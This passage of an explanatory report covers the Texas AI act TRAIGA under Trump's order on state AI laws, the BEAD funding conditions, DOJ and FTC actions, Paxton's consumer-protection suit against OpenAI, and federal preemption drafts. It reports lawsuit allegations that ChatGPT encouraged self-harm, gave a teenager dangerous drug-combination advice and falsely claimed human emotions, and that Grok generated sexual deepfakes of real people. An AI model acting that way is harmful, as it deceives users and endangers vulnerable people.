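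People guessing in early 2026 which state laws Commerce would list did not mention Texas's. A lawyer quoted in S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) considered Colorado's act and Illinois's biometric privacy law among the most likely targets. On February 19, Republican members of Congress Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York asked Commerce to include Colorado's act and New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of large models.

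TRAIGA still had some exposure:

- Commerce could have called Paxton's civil investigative demands compelled disclosure, although investigators demand documents from companies all the time.
- It could have said the same of the notices that health care providers must give patients.
- The act reaches anyone whose product Texans use, and Trump had complained about states regulating beyond their borders.
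- The ban on encouraging self-harm protects adults as well as children, so an exception for child safety would cover only part of it.

Commerce could also have listed Texas because of another statute. Adrian Shelley, in *Will Abbott and Paxton Enforce the Rules or Bow to Big Tech?*, counted seven other Texas AI laws from 2025 alone, including one that prohibits health insurers from using AI to deny benefits. A company could more plausibly call that law onerous than a ban on building a chatbot to cause suicides. But the Texas sandbox is an obvious candidate for the list of laws that promote innovation, so Commerce could have praised one part of TRAIGA while condemning another.

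The DTPA was much safer from the order. The order doesn't define the "State AI laws" it targets, but a general ban on deceptive advertising is hard to describe as one. Evans and Langworthy conceded in their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, that "existing laws of general applicability" already protect consumers from many AI risks. A case like the one against Pieces would have been an odd target for an administration promising to leave fraud laws alone.

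### The broadband money

The Texas Tribune put the BEAD money in question at up to $3.3 billion, which is the state's whole allocation. The order reaches only "non-deployment" funds, meaning what is left after a state has paid to build its networks. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, had cut construction costs by making states take new bids in 2025. NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal Texas Overview* (2025) gives the figures for Texas:

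| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total allocation | $3,312,616,455 |
| Cost of deployment | $1,257,675,573 |
| Left over | about $2.05 billion |

Texas could have lost about $2.05 billion. That figure fell slightly in October 2026, when NTIA approved changes that raised the state's construction awards to $1.3 billion, according to the Texas Comptroller. It was still far more than Paxton was likely to collect in penalties under TRAIGA.

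Commerce probably could not lawfully have withheld the money. The order applies the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The Supreme Court requires Congress to state grant conditions clearly enough for states to know what they are accepting, and Congress attached no AI condition to BEAD when it created the program in 2021. In July, the Senate voted 99–1 against adding one. NTIA approved the Texas construction plan on December 4, a week before Trump signed the order. The administration would probably have answered that the BEAD statute gives NTIA discretion over leftover money.

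Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a Senate subcommittee on February 10 that he would spend the funds "according to the statute", S&P Global reported, but when a senator asked how the order fitted with that statute, he said he was not "sufficiently familiar to answer".

### What the agencies did

The Justice Department set up its task force on time, in a memo dated January 9. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that Commerce's list of onerous laws, its BEAD conditions and the FTC's statement were all more than a month overdue. At that point, no state, including Texas, was on an official list, and the FCC had no deadline because its 90 days start with the list. It is unclear whether Commerce finished the review later in the year.

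The BEAD conditions were delayed much longer. NTIA's administrator announced on March 6 that the agency needed more time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In September NTIA decided to spend part of the $21 billion left nationwide on homes and businesses that still lacked adequate service. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) calculated that this extra round could take up to 97 days to settle the locations, 90 for bids and 90 for approval. NTIA would not issue guidance on other uses until it had a better idea of the cost. States were still waiting at the end of September, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Texas had not lost its leftover money because of TRAIGA, but it still did not know how it could spend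 it.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9 to block Colorado's AI act, and on April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the case. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* described this as apparently the first federal attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, both by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. LawAI had expected it to use other theories. Neither equal protection argument works against TRAIGA, which requires intent and has no exemption for diversity.

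It is unclear whether the task force was behind the Colorado filing. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* pointed out that the department's announcement never mentioned the task force. The announcement instead quoted the heads of the civil rights and civil divisions. In June, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News said the White House had given no indication of going to court against a state's AI law or withholding money. The Colorado filing shows that this was too strong, although the department had joined a company's lawsuit and had apparently not started one of its own.

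Colorado's legislature then repealed the challenged provision, according to Stateline. The federal filing may have contributed to the repeal, but efforts to amend the act had begun before the filing.

A later case was closer to what Texas regulates. In August the department backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). TRAIGA also restricts AI that produces unlawful sexual deepfakes. Its "sole intent" standard gives fewer companies a reason to challenge that restriction, but the Minnesota filing is a reason to doubt that the administration would leave a law alone because of its subject.

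The FTC published a draft policy statement in July, nearly four months late, and took comments until July 31. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that the agency would treat it as deceptive for a company to steer its system's outputs toward undisclosed objectives that users would not expect. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* describes the resulting argument that a company cannot obey both the FTC and a state law that pushes it to quietly distort accurate outputs, so federal law must prevail.

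The FTC's argument is weak because it assumes that a company adjusts its results without telling customers. A company that disclosed the adjustment could probably comply with both state and federal law. The policy statement also lacks the force of a statute, and a court would have to accept the FTC's reasoning before the statement could block any state law. It posed little threat to Texas in any case, because TRAIGA does not require companies to even out their results.

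The White House advisers delivered their recommendation for a federal statute in March. Axios described the four-page document as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan.

### The response in Texas

At the signing, Cruz stood beside Trump and described AI development as a race with China, saying the winner's values "will affect all of AI". Angela Paxton told The Texas Tribune that Congress's failure to agree on national rules was "baffling". She worried that the order, even with its exceptions, would discourage legislators from regulating AI. So far, that has not happened nationally. A policy director at the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that states introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, some of them from Republicans. But Axios reported that the White House was also calling legislators in Republican states to get bills changed, which a count of bills introduced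 would not reflect.

Ken Paxton and Governor Abbott appear to have taken no public position on the order in its first weeks. Shelley, Texas director of the advocacy group Public Citizen, wrote in January that nobody yet knew whether the two would enforce the state's AI laws or defer to Trump. His proposed test was whether they would act against xAI's chatbot Grok over sexualized images of women and, according to some reports, children.

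Abbott's earlier promise to protect federal funding did not settle the question, because the order did not prohibit state enforcement. If Commerce had put TRAIGA on its list, Texas would have had few quick ways to get it removed. The legislature had no regular session until January 2027, so Abbott would have had to call a special session to repeal or amend the act before then. Texas could instead have promised not to enforce the act, but that would have meant little without Paxton's agreement.

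## Texas lawsuits and new preemption bills, August 2025 to December 2026

On October 23, 2026, Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT. TRAIGA had been in force for almost ten months, but he relied on the DTPA and a child online safety law instead. By then, Congress was considering new preemption proposals, and the one with the most detailed public text would not have affected most of his case.

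### Enforcement without TRAIGA

In August 2025, two months after Abbott signed TRAIGA, Paxton opened an investigation into Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, a tool for building custom chatbots. *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) reports that he suspected the companies of marketing chatbots to children as mental health tools. Paxton had been investigating Character.AI since December 2024 under privacy statutes that fit the problem poorly. The new theory suited the DTPA much better, because the state can point to a false statement if a company presents a chatbot as a source of therapy when it isn't one.

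TRAIGA took effect in January 2026. Driscoll found that by June 5, Paxton had sued nobody under it and collected no penalties. The state's AI council had issued no guidance, and no sandbox participants had been announced. No TRAIGA lawsuit appears to have followed by early December.

The act itself caused some of that delay. Companies get 60 days to fix a violation after receiving a notice, so Paxton could not have sued under TRAIGA before March 2, even if he had sent a notice on January 1. He also needed an online complaint form in place before issuing any investigative demand under the act, and the form was not due until September. A company that fixed the problem after receiving a notice would not have been sued, so the absence of lawsuits doesn't prove that Paxton sent no notices.

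Driscoll argues that TRAIGA may outlast stricter laws because it bans harmful conduct without regulating how companies build or test their systems. That is plausible for federal challenges. But companies have little reason to challenge a law that nobody enforces, and Texas courts have yet to settle what TRAIGA means. They still have to reconcile its requirement that they construe its provisions broadly to protect consumers with its rule that a disparate impact alone does not prove discrimination.

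Paxton also used the DTPA frequently. In February 2026, Bracewell and Syed wrote in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* that he was applying the law well beyond traditional consumer protection and making his cases as risky as possible for technology companies. Over a few days in May, he sued Netflix, Discord, and Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp, and began investigating Meta's AI-powered smart glasses, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026).

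Most of these cases had little to do with AI, but two were models for the OpenAI suit. Against Discord, Paxton combined the DTPA with the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act, one of the laws he had cited in the 2024 Character.AI investigation. Cobler (2026) reported for The Texas Tribune that he accused the company of misleading users about safety and sought age verification for all users. He had used the same two laws against Snap in Collin County, north of Dallas, according to Bloomberg Government's *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety*. He later filed the OpenAI suit in Collin County too.

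### The case against OpenAI

The 67-page petition names six OpenAI entities and Altman, according to Radar Digital's *Texas sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT risks* (2026). It has one count under the DTPA and one under the SCOPE Act, and Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) sets out the allegations in each. The last column below gives the dispute each allegation seems likely to cause.

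| Allegation | Law | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is less reliable than OpenAI represents | DTPA | Which statements promised reliability |
| It promotes self-harm while OpenAI presents it as safe | DTPA | Whether "safe" was a factual claim or ordinary sales talk |
| It falsely presents itself as having human emotions | DTPA | Whether a chatbot's output counts as the company's own statement |
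| OpenAI failed to warn users of dangers | DTPA | What OpenAI knew, and whether it kept quiet to attract users |
| The free version has no age check, and the paid version asks for an age without verifying it | SCOPE Act | Whether OpenAI must check users who do not say they are minors |
| OpenAI does not verify parents or give them the required tools | SCOPE Act | Whether ChatGPT's existing parental controls are enough |

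The reliability claim is closest to the Pieces case, but Pieces had advertised a specific error rate that investigators could check. General assurances about safety are harder to prove false. The claim about human emotions is the most unusual because the alleged deception happens in the conversation rather than in an advertisement. If a court accepted this claim, the DTPA could apply to a company that advertised nothing about its chatbot, which would close part of the gap that TRAIGA was supposed to fill.

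Paxton cites several deaths to support these claims. Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine kratom, a herbal drug, with Xanax. The petition also cites mass shootings at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, by people who had used ChatGPT beforehand. The state does not have to prove harm under the DTPA, so the deaths matter mainly as evidence that OpenAI's assurances were false or that it knew of the risks. Bot Mutiny notes that Texas took some of these accounts from other people's lawsuits and from news reports, which makes them weaker evidence.

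Paxton was also late to sue OpenAI. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued the company and Altman in June, and eight more states, including Iowa, Arizona and Idaho, sued the company on October 14. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Sued by Florida AG Over Alleged Exploitation of ChatGPT Users* quotes a sentence from Uthmeier's complaint that attributes the company's rise to "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users (including Floridians)". The Texas petition contains almost the same sentence, with "Texans" in place of "Floridians".

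OpenAI replied that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and reduce risks, and that it wanted to help Texas and other states write policies for "the entire AI industry - not just one company" (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). The argument for industry-wide policies has some merit, because an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors. In response to the eight earlier lawsuits, OpenAI had pointed to its parental controls and conceded that no safety system is perfect.

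That response also suggests why Paxton left TRAIGA out. Its ban on encouraging self-harm would have required him to prove that OpenAI developed or deployed ChatGPT in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm. Failed safeguards may be evidence of carelessness, but they are also evidence that the company was trying to prevent the harm. To include a TRAIGA claim on October 23, Paxton would also have had to send OpenAI a notice by August 24 and then wait to see whether it fixed the problem. He could still add such a claim later, since the DTPA's remedies do not exclude those in other laws.

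### The orders Texas wants

Texas is asking for up to $10,000 for each DTPA violation, the return of OpenAI's gains from the alleged violations, and attorneys' fees. It puts its monetary claim at more than $1 million, but that is a standard category in Texas pleadings and is little guide to the likely total. At the maximum penalty, 100 violations would reach $1 million. If a court counted each misled subscriber as a separate violation, 100,000 subscribers would bring the maximum to $1 billion.

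The proposed injunction would bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas and require it to stop the chatbot from giving tips on suicide, eating disorders and violence. OpenAI could not release a new model to Texas users until a court-approved independent evaluator had reviewed its safeguards and approved the release.

The bar on minors goes further than the SCOPE Act, which requires companies to give parents tools for supervising a child's use of a service, implying that children may use it. OpenAI could also object that the bar violates the First Amendment. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors for that reason. An order to verify ages and identify parents would follow the statute much more closely.

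Paxton was asking a county court to require one company to get outside approval for its models. That would be stricter than the abandoned House Bill 1709, which would have had companies assess their own systems. It would also be stricter than federal policy, because the order Trump signed in June 2026 set up only voluntary reviews of the most advanced models.

A judge might well refuse to require outside approval of every future model. The DTPA lets courts stop deceptive acts, and a company can stop deceiving people about safety without such approval, by withdrawing the claim or proving it. Texas would probably answer that OpenAI's repeated failures make its assurances worthless, but the state would first have to prove those failures.

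### Grok and Elon Musk

Paxton, the Republican nominee for US Senate, filed the suit 11 days before the election. Klibanoff (2026) reported in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT, was helping to fund Paxton's campaign. Grok had drawn criticism for letting users make fake pornography from photographs of real people, including children. California's attorney general had opened an investigation, but Texas had taken no action. Klibanoff reported no explanation from Paxton for the difference.

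Shelley of Public Citizen had proposed this test in January, and by late October Paxton had not met it. A lawsuit over Grok would be legally difficult. Grok has many uses besides making deepfakes, so it would probably fall outside TRAIGA's "sole intent" standard, and a DTPA case would have to show deception.

Neither obstacle explains why there was no investigation. Paxton needs little justification to demand documents under the DTPA, and he had investigated DeepSeek partly over a claim about its model. Musk's donations are one possible explanation, but nothing public shows that they influenced Paxton. The OpenAI suit is easier to explain without the donations, because nine other states had already brought similar cases.

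### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment before formally introducing it. The draft would bar states from enforcing, for three years, any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States could still regulate what happens "upon or after the deployment" of a model.

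Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft also contained federal rules. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 50 people. Violations could cost them up to $1 million a day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office that names the main state laws affected. These laws include a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois. No Texas law is named.

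According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, the draft spares laws of general applicability and many AI-specific ones, including laws on companion chatbots. Paxton's case against OpenAI would therefore have survived almost intact. The DTPA and the SCOPE Act are not specific to AI, and his complaints concern what OpenAI told the public and how it offered ChatGPT to children, both matters of deployment.

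The remedies would have fared differently:

- Penalties for false safety claims would be safe, because they punish marketing.
- A bar on minors, age checks and parental tools would also be safe, because they control who uses a finished product.
- An order to stop ChatGPT from giving tips on suicide would probably be safe too, although OpenAI might have to retrain a model to obey it.
- Outside approval of new models would be the most exposed, because OpenAI would have to satisfy the evaluator before it could deploy anything.

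OpenAI could argue that the last remedy, a veto over unreleased models, in effect regulates their development. Texas would reply that OpenAI could develop any model it liked and would need approval only to offer it to Texans. Texas has the stronger argument on the text, since the draft preempts laws "specifically" about development and the DTPA is not such a law. But OpenAI could also argue that the veto conflicts with federal oversight. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists "independent verification organizations" among the draft's key defined terms. If Congress created its own system for checking advanced models, a court might find that a separate Texas evaluator conflicted with it.

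The draft would weaken TRAIGA, but much less than the moratorium would have. Most of TRAIGA's bans on private companies cover anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system, and the draft would suspend at most the bans on developing one. In the earlier example, where a firm's companion chatbot encouraged users to hurt themselves, Paxton could no longer sue the firm for developing the model, but he could sue it for deploying the chatbot, and the penalties would be the same. He would lose the ability to sue a company only if it built a harmful model and left others to release it.

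Even that loss might be smaller than it sounds, because the draft preempts laws about developing AI *models*, while TRAIGA regulates AI *systems*. A firm that builds a chatbot on someone else's model has developed a system but not a model. American Action Forum also questioned where development ends and deployment begins. A developer that updates its model every few weeks while millions of people use it is doing both at once, and companies would have strong reason to litigate the distinction.

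The draft might have given Texas more power than it took away. Trahan's office said state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards for advanced models. The 40 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in May 2025, without Paxton, had cited an earlier request for that kind of shared enforcement. Texas has no comparable safety law, so its attorney general would gain authority over the largest developers while losing a small part of TRAIGA.

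That bargain looks worse for states that already have such laws or want them. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said it did too little to justify blocking the states. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state legislators were also worried. A three-year limit may not reassure them, since Congress can extend a temporary ban, as it did with the internet tax moratorium.

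House plans that emerged in November came closer to what Carson wanted, because they would keep state laws stronger than the federal standard. Such a rule should not threaten the OpenAI suit, and Texas could defend even the outside evaluator as a stronger protection. TRAIGA's survival would be less certain. Its ban requires proof of intent, so if Congress adopted one that covered carelessness for chatbots that encourage self-harm, Texas might have trouble describing its own as stronger. Texans would then be better protected, but their attorney general would benefit only if Congress also let states enforce the federal rule.

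### The November elections

Paxton will not finish the OpenAI case because he ran for the Senate instead of seeking a fourth term. Nathan Johnson, a Democratic state senator from Dallas, won the race to succeed him in November. The last Democrat elected attorney general was Dan Morales in 1994, two years after he lost the airline advertising case at the Supreme Court.

Johnson's clearest record on AI is his vote for TRAIGA, which the Texas Senate passed 31–0. From January 2027 he will have almost sole power to enforce it. He will also inherit the suit against OpenAI and the private lawyers Paxton hired to run it, including Tony Buzbee, who defended Paxton at his 2023 impeachment trial. Johnson could keep the claims and drop the more ambitious remedies, or settle for disclosure duties like those Pieces accepted. He could also investigate Grok, which Paxton did not do.

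Because of the Democrats' midterm victory, Republicans will no longer control both chambers of Congress in January, and any preemption bill that has not passed by then will have to start again. All 47 Democratic senators voted to remove the moratorium in 2025, so a ban like Cruz's now has little chance. A narrower one might do better, since Trahan, a Democrat, helped write the June draft.
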